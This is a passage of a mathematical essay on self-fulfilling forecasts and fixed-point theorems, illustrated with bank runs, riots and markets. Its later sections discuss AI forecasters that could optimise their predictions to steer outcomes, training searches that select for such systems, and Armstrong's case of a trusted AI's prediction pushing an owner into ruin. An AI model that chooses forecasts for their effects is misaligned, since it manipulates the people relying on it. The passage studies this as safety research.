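Her proof constructs an increasing map without a fixed point on any incomplete lattice. She first finds a gap, which is a rising sequence and a falling sequence above it with no element between them. If the newspaper refuses to print 0.5, for example, the sequences could be 0.4, 0.49, 0.499, … and 0.6, 0.51, 0.501, …. The map sends each element below the gap to the first term of the rising sequence that is not at or below that element, so 0.45 goes to 0.49. It sends every other element to the first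 term of the falling sequence that is not at or above that element, so 0.55 goes to 0.51. The map is increasing, but it moves every element.

### Responses without downward jumps

For a single number, Tarski's 1955 paper also contains a stronger theorem, which allows the response to fall as long as it does not jump downward. The condition is that, for every forecast p,

lim sup R(q) as q rises to p ≤ R(p) ≤ lim inf R(q) as q falls to p.

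The lim sup is the highest value that the outcomes keep coming close to as q approaches p, and the lim inf is the lowest. If the outcomes have a limit on each side of p, the condition means that any jump at p is upward. Tarski called such functions quasi-increasing. He credited A. P. Morse with noticing in 1949 that this condition is enough for real functions.

Suppose R satisfies the condition and maps [0, 1] to itself. As before, let S be the set of forecasts with p ≤ R(p), and let u be its least upper bound.

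- R(u) is at least u. This is immediate if u belongs to S. Otherwise, forecasts in S approach u from below, and their outcomes are at least as high as they are. The lim sup from below is then at least u, and R(u) is at least the lim sup.
- R(u) is at most u. This is immediate if u = 1. Otherwise, every forecast q above u has R(q) < q, so the lim inf from above is at most u, and R(u) is at most the lim inf.

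Hence R(u) = u, and u is again the greatest consistent forecast. The mirror image of the argument gives the least one.

The theorem covers every continuous response, because the three quantities in the condition are then equal. It also covers every increasing response, because forecasts below p never lead to outcomes above R(p), and forecasts above p never lead to outcomes below it. Some responses that it covers are neither. Suppose a central bank lends more as the published chance of a run rises, but depositors panic at 0.5:

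R(p) = 0.5 − 0.6p for p below 0.5, and R(p) = 1.1 − 0.6p from 0.5 upward.

The outcome falls from 0.5 towards 0.2, jumps to 0.8 and falls again to 0.5. The forecasts 0.3125 and 0.6875 are both consistent.

According to *Nash Equilibrium in Games with Quasi-Monotonic Best-Responses* (Amir and De Castro, 2015), economists found special cases of this theorem several times without knowing of Tarski's version. In the 1960s and 1970s, McManus, and later Roberts and Sonnenschein, used one to study markets with a few identical firms. Each firm may cut its output when its rivals produce more, but never by so much that total output falls. This guarantees an equilibrium in which all firms produce the same amount, even if a firm's best output sometimes jumps.

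Amir and De Castro state the general form of this condition. For some number k, however large, and any two forecasts p < q,

R(q) − R(p) ≥ −k(q − p).

When the forecast rises, the outcome may rise by any amount but fall by at most k times the rise in the forecast. R(p) + kp is then increasing, so it has no downward jumps. Subtracting the continuous function kp cannot create one, so R has no downward jumps either.

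This limit on falls guarantees that a consistent forecast exists. Adding the uniqueness condition for strong responses, which limits rises, guarantees that there is exactly one, but the two conditions together rule out jumps in either direction.

Upward jumps also invalidate the uniqueness test for smooth responses, which requires a slope below 1 at every consistent forecast. The running example passes this test, with a slope of 0 at both 0.1 and 0.8, but it has two consistent forecasts because its graph jumps across the diagonal between them. Amir and De Castro prove that the test still rules out multiple consistent forecasts if the response jumps only downward, although such a response may have none.

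### Shifting the response

The construction of u also shows how the greatest consistent forecast moves when outside events change the response. Suppose that bad news about a bank raises R(p), or leaves it unchanged, at every forecast p. Every forecast in S stays there, and S may gain others, so the greatest consistent forecast cannot fall. A similar argument shows that the least one cannot fall either. *Comparing Equilibria* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1994) builds a general method for economic models on comparisons of this kind. Unlike methods based on derivatives, it works for large changes and for equilibria that do not vary smoothly.

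When the response curve rises, consistent forecasts between the least and the greatest can fall. If bad news raises the bank-run curve of Oesterheld and colleagues by 0.01 everywhere, the consistent forecasts 0.1 and 0.9 rise to about 0.118 and 0.925, but the middle one falls from 0.6 to about 0.557.

The result gives the direction of a change but not its size. Suppose the chance of a run is 0.1 when the forecast is below 0.5, and 0.5 when the forecast is 0.5 or higher. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.5 are then both consistent. If good news lowers the higher chance from 0.5 to 0.49, the greatest consistent forecast drops from 0.5 to 0.1.

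### Iteration from the bottom

The proof of the theorem does not give a procedure for finding u. A natural procedure is to start with the lowest forecast, 0, and apply R repeatedly. If R is increasing, the forecasts never fall, because 0 ≤ R(0), applying R to both sides gives R(0) ≤ R(R(0)), and so on. They also never exceed any consistent forecast p*, because 0 ≤ p* implies R(0) ≤ R(p*) = p*, and the same argument applies at every later step. The forecasts therefore approach a limit no greater than the least consistent forecast.

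If R is continuous, the limit is itself consistent, so it is the least consistent forecast. If R jumps at the limit, it may not be. Take

f(p) = 0.25 + p/2 for p below 0.5, and f(p) = 0.8 from 0.5 upward.

Starting from 0, the revised forecasts are 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375, 0.46875 and so on, each halving the distance to 0.5. But a forecast of 0.5 leads to an outcome of 0.8, so restarting from 0.5 gives 0.8, the only consistent forecast.

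An editor could easily miss this. After ten revisions the forecast is about 0.4995 and the chance of a run after publication is about 0.4998, so the forecast looks almost perfect. It is useful if the editor prints it exactly, but rounding it to 50% raises the chance of a run to 80%.

Cousot and Cousot (1979), in *Constructive Versions of Tarski's Fixed Point Theorems*, turn restarting into a general method. Whenever the revisions approach a limit without reaching a fixed point, the forecaster takes their least upper bound and continues from there. The method may need infinitely many restarts, but it must end because a sequence that kept rising would eventually run out of elements in the lattice. It ends at the least fixed point. This gives another proof of the theorem, but the method is practical only if few restarts are needed and the forecaster can calculate R without publishing.

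One restart may not be enough. Olszewski (2021), in *On sequences of iterations of increasing and continuous mappings on complete lattices*, constructs a game in which two players repeatedly choose their highest best response to each other. Starting from 0, their actions approach 1. Restarted from 1, they approach 2. A second restart, from 2, takes them to 3, where they stay.

Starting from 1 can avoid the need for restarts. If R is increasing and people act when the forecast is at or above their cutoff, R has no jump when approached from above, so revisions from 1 fall to the greatest consistent forecast without a restart. For f, the first revision from 1 gives 0.8. If people act only when the forecast is strictly above their cutoff, restarts may instead be needed when starting from 1.

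### Granovetter's crowd

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) gives an example in which the least fixed point is extremely sensitive to the response. A hundred people stand in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must riot before that person joins. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. They bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 riot.

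Granovetter then replaces the person with threshold 1 by someone with threshold 2. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows, so the riot ends with one rioter.

Suppose a newspaper predicts that k people in the crowd will riot, and each person joins if k is at least their threshold. Then R(k) is the number of people with thresholds of k or less.

| Forecast | Rioters with thresholds 0 to 99 | Rioters after one threshold changes from 1 to 2 |
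|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 50 | 51 | 51 |
| 99 | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The only consistent forecast for the first crowd is 100, and the second crowd has two, 1 and 100. Replacing one person lowers R by one rioter at a single forecast, but this moves the least fixed point from 100 to 1. The greatest fixed point stays at 100, so everyone in the second crowd would still riot if they all expected 100 rioters. Only one person riots because people in Granovetter's model react to those who have already joined, which amounts to iterating R from zero.

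Here, a small error is also poor evidence that a forecast is close to a consistent one. In the first crowd, every forecast from 0 to 99 is wrong by exactly one person, even the forecast of 0, which is 100 away from the only consistent forecast. R rises here by one rioter for each additional rioter in the forecast, so it is not a contraction, and the error bounds for contractions do not apply.

Granovetter concluded that it is hazardous to infer people's dispositions from what their group does. A reporter would describe the first group as "a crowd of radicals" and the second as solid citizens watching one troublemaker, yet the groups are almost identical. Real crowds may be less sensitive to such small differences. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in individual behaviour can reduce this sensitivity. For instance, if one person in the second crowd joined on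 impulse after the first window broke, there would be two rioters and the cascade would restart.

### Forecasts of several quantities

One forecast of several probabilities counts as higher than another if none of its entries is lower and at least one is higher. Under this order, the set of all such forecasts is a complete lattice, although some forecasts are not comparable. For two banks, (0.8, 0.1) is neither higher nor lower than (0.1, 0.8). R is increasing if raising the forecast for any bank never lowers the chance of a run at any bank.

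Suppose each of two banks has a 0.1 chance of a run if the forecast for that bank is below 0.5. If the forecast is 0.5 or more, the chance is 0.8 when the other bank's forecast is below 0.5 and 0.9 otherwise. The four consistent forecasts are (0.1, 0.1), (0.8, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.9).

The fixed points form a complete lattice, but this example shows that their least upper bound among the fixed points can differ from their least upper bound among all forecasts. Among all forecasts, the least upper bound of (0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8) is (0.8, 0.8), which is not consistent because both banks are then at 0.9. Among the consistent forecasts, it is (0.9, 0.9). To prove that such a consistent forecast always exists, Tarski restricts R to the forecasts from the first bound upward, here (0.8, 0.8). R maps this smaller lattice to itself, so R has a least fixed point there.

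With several quantities, revisions can cycle even though R is increasing. This cannot happen with a single number, because later revisions never reverse the direction of the first. Olszewski gives the example of two colleagues whose joint output equals the smaller of their efforts. Each one's best response is to match the other's effort, so if they start at 0.2 and 0.7, they swap efforts in every round. The cycle lies between two fixed points, (0.2, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.7). Olszewski proves that whenever R is increasing and continuous, the revisions from any start eventually lie between two fixed points that depend on the start, up to an error that vanishes in the limit.

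The theorem on responses without downward jumps does not extend to several quantities. Suppose that depositors at bank A panic when the forecast for bank B reaches 0.5, so A's chance of a run jumps from 0.1 to 0.8. People who leave A take their money to B, so B's chance of a run is 1 − x when the forecast for A is x. Neither response jumps downward, but no pair of forecasts is consistent. The forecast for A would have to be 0.1 or 0.8, since A's chance takes no other value. If it is 0.1, the forecast for B must be 0.9, which makes A's chance 0.8. If it is 0.8, the forecast for B must be 0.2, which makes A's chance 0.1.

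Amir and De Castro show that a consistent pair exists if each quantity depends only on the other's forecast, one response has no downward jumps, and the other is continuous and increasing. Combining the two responses then gives a single response without downward jumps, to which Tarski's theorem applies. In the example, combining an upward jump with a falling response produced a downward jump.

### Forecasts of whole distributions

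A newspaper could also publish a probability for every possible number of bank failures. The usual order on such forecasts is the stochastic order, in which one forecast is at least as high as another if, for every number n, it gives at least as high a probability to n or more failures.

Suppose one forecast gives equal chances to 0 and 2 failures, and another gives probability 1 to exactly 1 failure. The first gives a probability of 0.5 to at least one failure and 0.5 to at least two, while the second gives 1 and 0. Neither forecast is higher than the other, but they have a least upper bound, found by taking the larger probability at each level. The result is 1 and 0.5, which means equal chances of 1 and 2 failures. Kertz and Rösler show in *Complete Lattices of Probability Measures with Applications to Martingale Theory* that distributions of a single number form a complete lattice under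 this order. The Knaster–Tarski theorem therefore applies to a quantity with fixed bounds, such as a number of banks. If publishing a higher distribution never leads to a lower distribution of outcomes, some published distribution is exactly right.

Scarsini and Müller (2006) found, however, that joint distributions of several quantities typically do not form a lattice. The standard counterexample needs only two quantities with two values each. It appears in *Monotone Comparative Statics without Lattices* (Che, Kim and Kojima, 2026), which takes it from work by Kamae, Krengel and O'Brien. Suppose that two banks, A and B, may each fail. One forecast gives a chance of one half that both fail and one half that neither does. The other gives a chance of one half that only A fails and one half that only B does.

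In the stochastic order for joint distributions, a lower forecast must not give a higher probability to any event that further failures cannot undo, such as "A fails" or "at least one bank fails". A forecast below both of these therefore has three limits:

- The chance that both fail is 0, as in the second forecast.
- The chance that at least one fails is at most 0.5, as in the first forecast.
- The chance that A fails is at most 0.5, and so is the chance that B fails.

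One lower bound gives equal chances to no failures and to a failure of A alone, and another does the same with B in place of A. A greatest lower bound would have to be at least as high as both, so each bank would fail with probability 0.5. Since the two banks can never fail together, one of them would be certain to fail. That breaks the second limit, so there is no greatest lower bound.

The Knaster–Tarski theorem does not apply to this set, but increasing responses still have consistent forecasts. Davis's converse concerns lattices, so it does not contradict this. Che and colleagues prove that an increasing map has a least and a greatest fixed point if the set is compact, it has a lowest and a highest element, and the order is preserved in limits. Joint distributions of bank failures meet these conditions. The lowest element is certainty that no bank fails, and the highest is certainty that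 all do. These conditions are enough because iterating from the lowest element requires least upper bounds only for rising sequences, and those exist even when two incomparable forecasts have no least upper bound.

The fixed points then need not form a lattice, because two of them may have several minimal upper bounds instead of a single least one. Sabarwal (2025), in *Order nearest comparative statics of equilibria*, gives the example of an industry in which firms choose between no plant, a medium plant and a large one as demand changes. The joint distribution of plant size and demand in one quarter determines the next quarter's through an increasing map, whose fixed points are the distributions that repeat every quarter. These are all the mixtures of four distributions. They do not form a lattice, but there is a least one, in which demand is low and every firm has shut down, and a greatest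 one, in which demand is high and every firm runs a large plant.

### Decreasing responses

When a higher forecast never leads to a higher outcome, R reverses order, so R², the map that applies R twice, preserves it. The Knaster–Tarski theorem therefore applies to R² but not to R. On a complete lattice, this gives R² a least fixed point a and a greatest fixed point b.

R maps each of these two forecasts to the other. If x is a fixed point of R², so is R(x), and therefore R(b) is at least a. Applying R to both sides reverses the inequality and gives b ≤ R(a). Since R(a) is also a fixed point of R², it cannot be above b. Hence R(a) = b, and R(b) = R(R(a)) = a. If a and b are different, an editor who prints a and then keeps printing the latest outcome will alternate between them forever.

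The downward step R illustrates this. It gives an outcome of 0.8 for forecasts below the cutoff of 0.5 and 0.1 for forecasts at or above it. Applying R twice gives the upward step of the running example, which has fixed points 0.1 and 0.8. R maps each of these points to the other, so neither is a consistent forecast.

Every fixed point of R is also a fixed point of R², so any consistent forecast lies between a and b. If a and b are equal, then R(a) = a and there is exactly one consistent forecast, whether or not R is continuous. For example, if the downward step has its cutoff at 0.9, then R² gives 0.8 for every forecast, so 0.8 is the only consistent forecast.

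Roy and Sabarwal (2010), in *Monotone Comparative Statics for Games With Strategic Substitutes*, study games with decreasing responses, where each player does less when the others do more. They report that no two equilibria are comparable, so the equilibria form a complete lattice only if there is exactly one. The same holds for forecasts when the response R is decreasing. If p and q were consistent and p were below q, then R(p) would be at least R(q), so p would be at least q, a contradiction. Since any two numbers are comparable, a decreasing response to a forecast of a single number has at most one consistent forecast. To guarantee that an equilibrium exists, Roy and Sabarwal use continuity and a generalization of Brouwer's theorem.

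With two quantities, reversing one scale can sometimes turn decreasing responses into increasing ones. Suppose that depositors who fear a run at one bank move their money to the other, so that each bank's chance of a run is 0.8 if the other's forecast is below 0.5 and 0.1 otherwise. Both responses jump downward. But if the newspaper publishes bank B's chance of survival instead of its chance of a run, a higher published figure for either bank can raise the other's figure but never lower it. The Knaster–Tarski theorem then applies. Expressed as chances of a run, (0.8, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8) are both consistent forecasts.

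The trick fails for three banks in a ring, where A's chance of a run depends on the forecast for B, B's on the forecast for C, and C's on the forecast for A. If the forecast for A is 0.8, the forecast for C must be 0.1, so the forecast for B must be 0.8, and A's chance is then 0.1. A forecast of 0.1 for A likewise leads to a chance of 0.8, so no set of forecasts for the three banks is consistent.

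## When several forecasts are consistent

An increasing response function R has a least and a greatest consistent forecast, which may be far apart. In the running example, the newspaper can print 0.1 or 0.8 and be right either way. R then restricts the possible values for the chance of a run but does not determine which one holds.

### Bounds on the outcome

An editor who knows that R is increasing and continuous can calculate the lowest and highest consistent forecasts by applying R repeatedly, starting from 0 and from 1. All consistent forecasts lie between the two sequences at every step, so the editor can stop early and still have valid bounds. If the sequences approach the same limit, only one forecast is consistent. This can happen even when R is too steep for Banach's theorem to apply.

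*Strategic complementarity in games* (Vives and Vravosinos, 2024) surveys similar results for games in which each player does more when the others do more. In these games, the bounds hold even if the players have no shared belief about what will happen. Suppose each player rules out every action that is always worse than some other action, then does the same given what the others have ruled out, and so on. The highest and lowest actions that remain for each player are the ones they play in the greatest and least equilibria.

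The equilibria can also be ranked by how good they are for the players. If each player gains when the others do more, the greatest equilibrium is best for everyone. But when withdrawals leave less money for the remaining depositors, every depositor prefers the equilibrium with the fewest withdrawals.

When R rises, neither the lowest nor the highest consistent forecast can fall, but the set of consistent forecasts rises only in a weak sense. Suppose bad news raises the two outcomes in the running example from 0.1 and 0.8 to 0.2 and 0.9. For every old consistent forecast there is a higher new one, and for every new one there is a lower old one. Che, Kim and Kojima (2021), in *Weak Monotone Comparative Statics*, call this the weak set order. The strong set order also requires that, for any old consistent forecast and any new one, the higher of the two be consistent after the change. This fails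 for the old forecast 0.8 and the new forecast 0.2, because 0.8 is no longer consistent. The chance of a run could therefore fall from 0.8 to 0.2 after bad news if depositors happened to switch from panic to calm.

Revising the forecast repeatedly rules out such a switch. Vives and Vravosinos report that after an upward shift, repeated best responses from any old equilibrium lead to a new one that is at least as high. In the example, revising from 0.8 leads to 0.9. They also cite Echenique's result that an equilibrium is unstable if it moves down continuously as the responses move up. The middle forecast on the bank-run curve is an example.

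### Spreading the cutoffs

A threshold response describes depositors who all panic at the same figure. If their cutoffs differ, the jump becomes a slope. Let the cutoffs follow a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation σ. Let the chance of a run rise from 0.1 to 0.8 in proportion to the share of depositors whose cutoffs are at or below the forecast. Then

R(p) = 0.1 + 0.7 Φ((p − 0.5)/σ),

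where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z. The slope is steepest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.7/(σ√(2π)), or about 0.279/σ.

| σ | Steepest slope | Consistent forecasts | Slope at each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.79 | 0.10, 0.53, 0.80 | 0.001, 2.68, 0.03 |
| 0.25 | 1.12 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.65 |

When σ is 0.1, the response is still close to a jump. Revision moves forecasts away from the middle one, which is about 0.5285. Any starting forecast below it leads to 0.10, and any above it leads to 0.80.

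When σ is 0.4, R is a contraction, so it has one consistent forecast. When σ is 0.25, R is not a contraction, but it still has only one. For forecasts above 0.5, the outcome comes closest to the forecast near 0.62, where it is about 0.04 lower than the forecast. Revisions that start from a forecast of 1 move slowly past 0.62 and reach 0.163 after 17 steps, while revisions that start from 0 approach 0.16 from below.

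The number of consistent forecasts drops from three to one when σ reaches about 0.19, well before R becomes a contraction at 0.279. Between these values of σ, the steepest slope alone does not show whether the consistent forecast is unique. For example, when σ is 0.25, raising the chance of a run by 0.05 at every forecast leaves the slopes unchanged but increases the number of consistent forecasts from one to three (0.29, 0.5 and 0.71).

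### Sudden shifts

Suppose σ stays at 0.1 while depositors slowly become more nervous, so that their average cutoff falls. The lowest consistent forecast rises only slightly at first, from 0.10 when the average cutoff is 0.5 to 0.13 when it is 0.3. At an average cutoff of about 0.296, the lowest and middle forecasts merge and disappear. When the average cutoff is 0.29, the only consistent forecast is 0.80.

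If the average cutoff drops from 0.3 to 0.29, an editor who keeps printing the latest outcome may not notice the change immediately. The forecast takes eight revisions to rise from 0.13 to 0.22, and then only four more to reach 0.80.

Calming the depositors slightly does not reverse the shift. If their average cutoff returns to 0.3 or 0.5, a forecast of 0.80 is still consistent, and revision stays there. Once the average cutoff exceeds about 0.60, no high forecast is consistent, and revision falls back to about 0.10.

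If small errors in the forecast take longer to shrink under repeated revision, this can be a sign that the lowest consistent forecast is close to disappearing. As the average cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the slope at that forecast rises from 0.001 to 0.70, so errors shrink more slowly even though the forecast itself has barely moved. The slope reaches 1 when the forecast disappears. If all depositors share one cutoff, there is no warning, because the slope stays at zero until the low forecast stops being consistent.

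When σ is 0.4, there is only one consistent forecast, and it rises from 0.34 to 0.68 without any sudden jump as the average cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.3.

### Increasing responses with one fixed point

An increasing response can have a unique consistent forecast even if it is very steep. Suppose R is concave, so that equal rises in the forecast add less and less to the outcome, and suppose R(0) is above 0. If p and q were both consistent, with p below q, then p would be a fraction t = p/q of the way from 0 to q. Concavity would give

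R(p) ≥ (1 − t)R(0) + tR(q) = (1 − t)R(0) + p > p,

which contradicts R(p) = p.

For example, R(p) = 0.05 + 0.9√p is infinitely steep at 0, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. But it is concave, and its only consistent forecast is about 0.907. Repeated revision starting from 0 gives 0.05, 0.25, 0.50, 0.69, 0.80 and so on, approaching that forecast. Without the added 0.05, R(0) would be 0, and both 0 and 0.81 would be consistent.

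Du proved a version of the theorem for several quantities in 1990. As *Dynamic Programming* (2024) explains, the Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that a consistent forecast exists, and concavity makes it unique if the response to the lowest forecast is strictly higher than that forecast in every entry. A lemma in *Wealth Preferences and the Upper Tail of Consumption* (2025) adds that repeated revision converges to the consistent forecast from any starting point. *Economic Networks* (2022) extends the theorem to responses that meet the condition only after several revisions from the lowest forecast. Suppose forecasts x and y for two banks lead to chances 0.1 + 0.5√y and 0.8√x. Revising from (0, 0) gives (0.1, 0) and then about (0.1, 0.25). Both entries are now positive, so there is exactly one consistent pair, about (0.47, 0.55).

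*Unique Tarski Fixed Points* (Marinacci and Montrucchio, 2017) gives a more general condition. An increasing response has exactly one fixed point if it is concave between any two comparable forecasts and has no fixed point on what the paper calls the lower perimeter. When forecasts are lists of probabilities, the lower perimeter is the set of forecasts with at least one entry at its minimum.

Concavity can also make a response a contraction under a different measure of distance. *Equilibrium in Production Chains with Multiple Upstream Partners* (2019) notes that Marinacci and Montrucchio use the Thompson metric, which compares positive quantities by the logarithms of their ratios. If the response is 0.9√p, forecasts in the ratio 4 to 1 lead to outcomes in the ratio 2 to 1, so each revision halves this distance. Adding 0.05 to both outcomes brings their ratio closer to 1. Zero is infinitely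 far from every positive forecast, so the lower perimeter needs separate treatment in the theorem.

A mirror-image theorem applies to convex responses that have no fixed point on the upper perimeter. The smoothed threshold is convex below 0.5, and a forecast of 0.5 leads to an outcome of 0.45, so there is exactly one consistent forecast between 0 and 0.5 for every value of σ, however steep the threshold is. There may be others above 0.5, where the smoothed threshold is concave.

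*When and what to learn in a changing world* (2025) applies the convex version to someone who pays a fixed cost each time they gather information. The value of their best plan is a fixed point of an increasing, convex map. The upper limit is the value of always knowing the truth without paying. A fixed point cannot come arbitrarily close to this limit, because even the best plan falls short of it by at least one payment.

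The number of fixed points can also depend on which candidates are allowed. *Uniqueness of Recursive Utility with Unbounded Consumption and Non-Expected Utility* (Montrucchio and Stanca, 2026) studies people whose utility today depends on their expected utility tomorrow. Even if consumption is always 1 and nothing is uncertain, the equation for utility has infinitely many solutions. In one of them utility is always 1, and in the others it grows without limit or shrinks towards zero. Concavity makes the solution unique only among utilities that stay within fixed multiples of consumption.

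### Private information and public forecasts

So far, depositors have reacted to the forecast according to a fixed rule. In a global game, they also reason about what other depositors have seen. The economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced such games in 1993, and Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied them to currency crises in 1998.

Let a bank's strength θ be the smallest share of depositors whose withdrawals would break it. A bank with θ at or below 0 fails even if nobody withdraws, and one with θ above 1 survives even if everybody does. Depositors withdraw if they think the chance of failure is at least c. If everyone knows that θ is 0.5, two outcomes are possible: all depositors withdraw and the bank fails, or all stay and it survives.

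Now suppose each depositor sees only a private estimate of θ with a small random error. A depositor whose estimate is far below 0 withdraws whatever the others do. A depositor with a slightly higher estimate expects many others to have estimates that low and withdraws too, and the same reasoning extends to higher estimates. The opposite reasoning works downward from estimates far above 1. The two meet at a single cutoff, below which depositors withdraw and above which they leave their money in.

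A depositor at this cutoff, with no other information, considers every share of withdrawals from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the bank fails below some strength θ*, this depositor puts the chance of failure at 1 − θ*. That chance must equal c, so θ* = 1 − c. If c is 0.5, only banks weaker than 0.5 fail.

Public information can restore the other equilibria. Suppose everyone also sees a public estimate y of the bank's strength. The public estimate has precision α and each private estimate has precision β, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error. If depositors withdraw when their private estimate is at most x*, two conditions determine the equilibrium.

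1. At strength θ*, withdrawals are just enough to break the bank, so Φ(√β(x* − θ*)) = θ*.
2. A depositor with estimate x* puts the chance of failure at c. Their belief about θ is normal, with precision α + β and mean (αy + βx*)/(α + β).

Eliminating x* gives

α(θ* − y) − √β Φ⁻¹(θ*) = √(α + β) Φ⁻¹(c),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The slope of Φ⁻¹ is at least √(2π), so the left side falls as θ* rises if α is small enough. There is exactly one equilibrium for every public estimate if and only if

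α ≤ √(2πβ).

In terms of standard deviations, the private error must be at most √(2π), or about 2.5, times the square of the public error. If the private error is 0.1, the public error must be at least 0.2. Halving the public error cuts the largest allowed private error to a quarter.

A published forecast is public information, so more accurate evidence can create several consistent forecasts where there was only one. Suppose a newspaper prints the chance of a run along with its estimate of the bank's strength, which is 0.5. Let c be 0.5 and the private error 0.1. If the newspaper's error is 0.25, the bank fails when its strength is below 0.5, and the only consistent forecast is 50%. If the newspaper's error is 0.15, the bank may fail below 0.02, 0.5 or 0.98, depending on what depositors expect of one another. The corresponding forecasts are 0.06%, 50% and 99.94%, and each is correct if depositors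 coordinate on it. The newspaper can then determine which equilibrium occurs by printing its forecast, provided depositors expect one another to believe it.

Better private information favours uniqueness only if it does not also improve the public estimate. If the newspaper publishes the average of n depositors' private estimates, α equals nβ. The uniqueness condition then requires a private error of at least n/√(2π), or about 0.4 when n = 1. With a private error of 0.1, publishing one depositor's estimate is enough to allow several equilibria.

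The condition assumes that errors are normally distributed and that depositors can follow a long chain of reasoning about one another. It also leaves out what depositors learn by watching others withdraw. It shows how precision can matter, but actual depositors may react differently.

### Forecasters that ignore their own influence

When several forecasts are consistent, the way a forecaster searches for one can determine which outcome occurs. Treutlein and Hudson study an AI system that adjusts its forecast to match its beliefs without trying to change the outcome. In training, a stop-gradient produces this behaviour by holding the outcome R(p) fixed in the calculation of how to improve p.

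Under a smooth, strictly proper scoring rule, each step changes the forecast by

αk(p)(R(p) − p),

where α is now the step size and k(p) depends on the scoring rule. For squared error, this is partial revision. Treutlein and Hudson prove that small enough steps converge to a consistent forecast from any start close to it, if the slope of R there is below 1 and k is positive. On the smoothed threshold with σ = 0.1, the system therefore settles at 0.10 or 0.80, depending on whether it starts below or above 0.5285. It does not compare the two outcomes.

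A system may observe only whether each run occurred, not its probability. The steps are then correct on average, but chance can determine which consistent forecast they approach. Suppose the forecast starts at 0.5 and moves a tenth of the way towards 1 after a run, or towards 0 otherwise. One run raises it to 0.55, where the chance of another is 0.58, so on average it then moves towards 0.80. Without a run, it falls to 0.45 and then tends to move towards 0.10. Later unexpected outcomes can still reverse the direction.

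A prediction market may have no single forecaster who selects the outcome. Treutlein and Hudson model the market forecast as a weighted average of the traders' reports. Under squared error, the report of a trader with weight w differs from the actual chance by at most w/2 times the slope of R. At a slope of 2.79, for example, a trader with 1% of the weight is wrong by at most 0.014. If every trader's weight is this small, the market forecast is close to a consistent one, but this result does not determine which.

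Treutlein and Hudson favour such systems over ones that choose a forecast for its effects, because the former report their beliefs and do not optimize their choice among consistent forecasts. They still think it is safest to ask only about events that the forecast cannot influence. A stop-gradient can also fail if developers try many training settings and keep those with the lowest total error. This search selects for systems that make outcomes easier to predict, even if each training step excludes that effect.

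A forecaster may also reach a consistent forecast without a detailed model of itself. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* describes a system whose only information about itself is that its predictions usually come true. By using this as ordinary evidence about the future, the system could help to confirm a forecast it had no other reason to make.

### Armstrong's perverse donor

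Even a unique consistent forecast may be a bad one. In *Predicting perverse donors*, Stuart Armstrong imagines a donor who has written a cheque for £1,000,000 but first asks the recipient to predict the amount. If the prediction is £P, the donor gives £(P − 1) instead, but never less than £0, so the only correct prediction is £0. If the donor gives £(P + 1), up to a maximum of £2,000,000, the only correct prediction is £2,000,000. In both cases, the amount on the original cheque has no effect on the result.

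Armstrong concludes that a self-confirming prediction need not resemble what would have happened without it. Allowing small errors doesn't solve this problem, because if a prediction may be wrong by £1, every amount from £0 to £2,000,000 is acceptable. A commenter asks why the recipient wouldn't name a large sum. Armstrong replies that someone who wanted money would obviously do that, but the example concerns a system that aims for accuracy.

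A £1 adjustment can have such a large effect because the donor's response has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. If the constant L were below 1 and publishing the original amount changed the outcome by £1, the error bound for contractions would put the consistent forecast within £1/(1 − L) of the original amount. For L = 0.9, that is at most £10 away. A small direct effect can therefore move the consistent forecast a long way only if L is close to 1 or larger.

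Armstrong doubts that real donors are so sensitive to predictions. He expects self-confirming forecasts mainly where events could easily go either way. He worries more about predictions that suggest a new course of action. If a trusted AI system predicts zero profit for a healthy company, the owner may close it and make the prediction true. If it predicts ten times the company's value, the owner may stake everything on the one project that could earn that much.

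One commenter objects that a simple predictor trained on past data would not discover such unusual forecasts, because its data contain no examples of them. Armstrong answers that it could learn gradually, since even ordinary predictions change behaviour a little. If R is increasing, small revisions cannot get past a consistent forecast on the way to an extreme one. With the donor's response, no consistent forecast lies between £1,000,000 and the extreme, so small revisions can reach it.

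Another commenter suggests predicting what would happen if the system gave no forecast. This removes the feedback, but the answer may be wrong once people read it. The approach also assumes that people would behave normally if they expected a forecast and the system gave none.

A third reply supposes instead that the donor gives £(P + 1) when the prediction, £P, is below £1,000,000 and £(P − 1) when it is £1,000,000 or more. Repeatedly revising the prediction to match the gift now moves it towards the original cheque, until it alternates between £999,999 and £1,000,000. No prediction is exactly right, because the gift drops when the prediction reaches £1,000,000, but the recipient gets about as much as the donor first intended.

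## Randomised forecasts when no single forecast is consistent

If the public's response jumps downward, every forecast a newspaper could print may be wrong. A newspaper that publishes regularly can vary its forecast from issue to issue so that the errors cancel. In 2025, Perdomo proved that some way of doing this passes a wide range of accuracy tests, however the public responds. In 2026, Farina and Perdomo proved a similar result for machine-learning models. Neither proof assumes that the response is continuous, weak or increasing.

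### Calibration and multicalibration

A forecaster is calibrated if, for every value v, the event happens on a share v of the occasions when the forecast was v. Multicalibration requires the same within each group on a list, such as small banks and large banks. Perdomo expresses both conditions with one formula. Let x stand for the known features of a case, p for the published forecast and y for the outcome that follows publication. A test is a function c(x, p) with values between −1 and 1, and a forecaster passes it to within α if

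|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ α,

where E is the average over cases, forecasts and outcomes. A forecaster who passes every test on a list is performatively multicalibrated for that list.

How much this guarantees depends on which tests are on the list. The test c = 1 only compares the average forecast with the average outcome. A test that equals 1 for small banks and 0 for others makes the same comparison among small banks. A test that equals 1 only when the forecast is exactly 0.5 checks that forecast alone. A forecaster who passes all tests of this last kind with no error gives only consistent forecasts.

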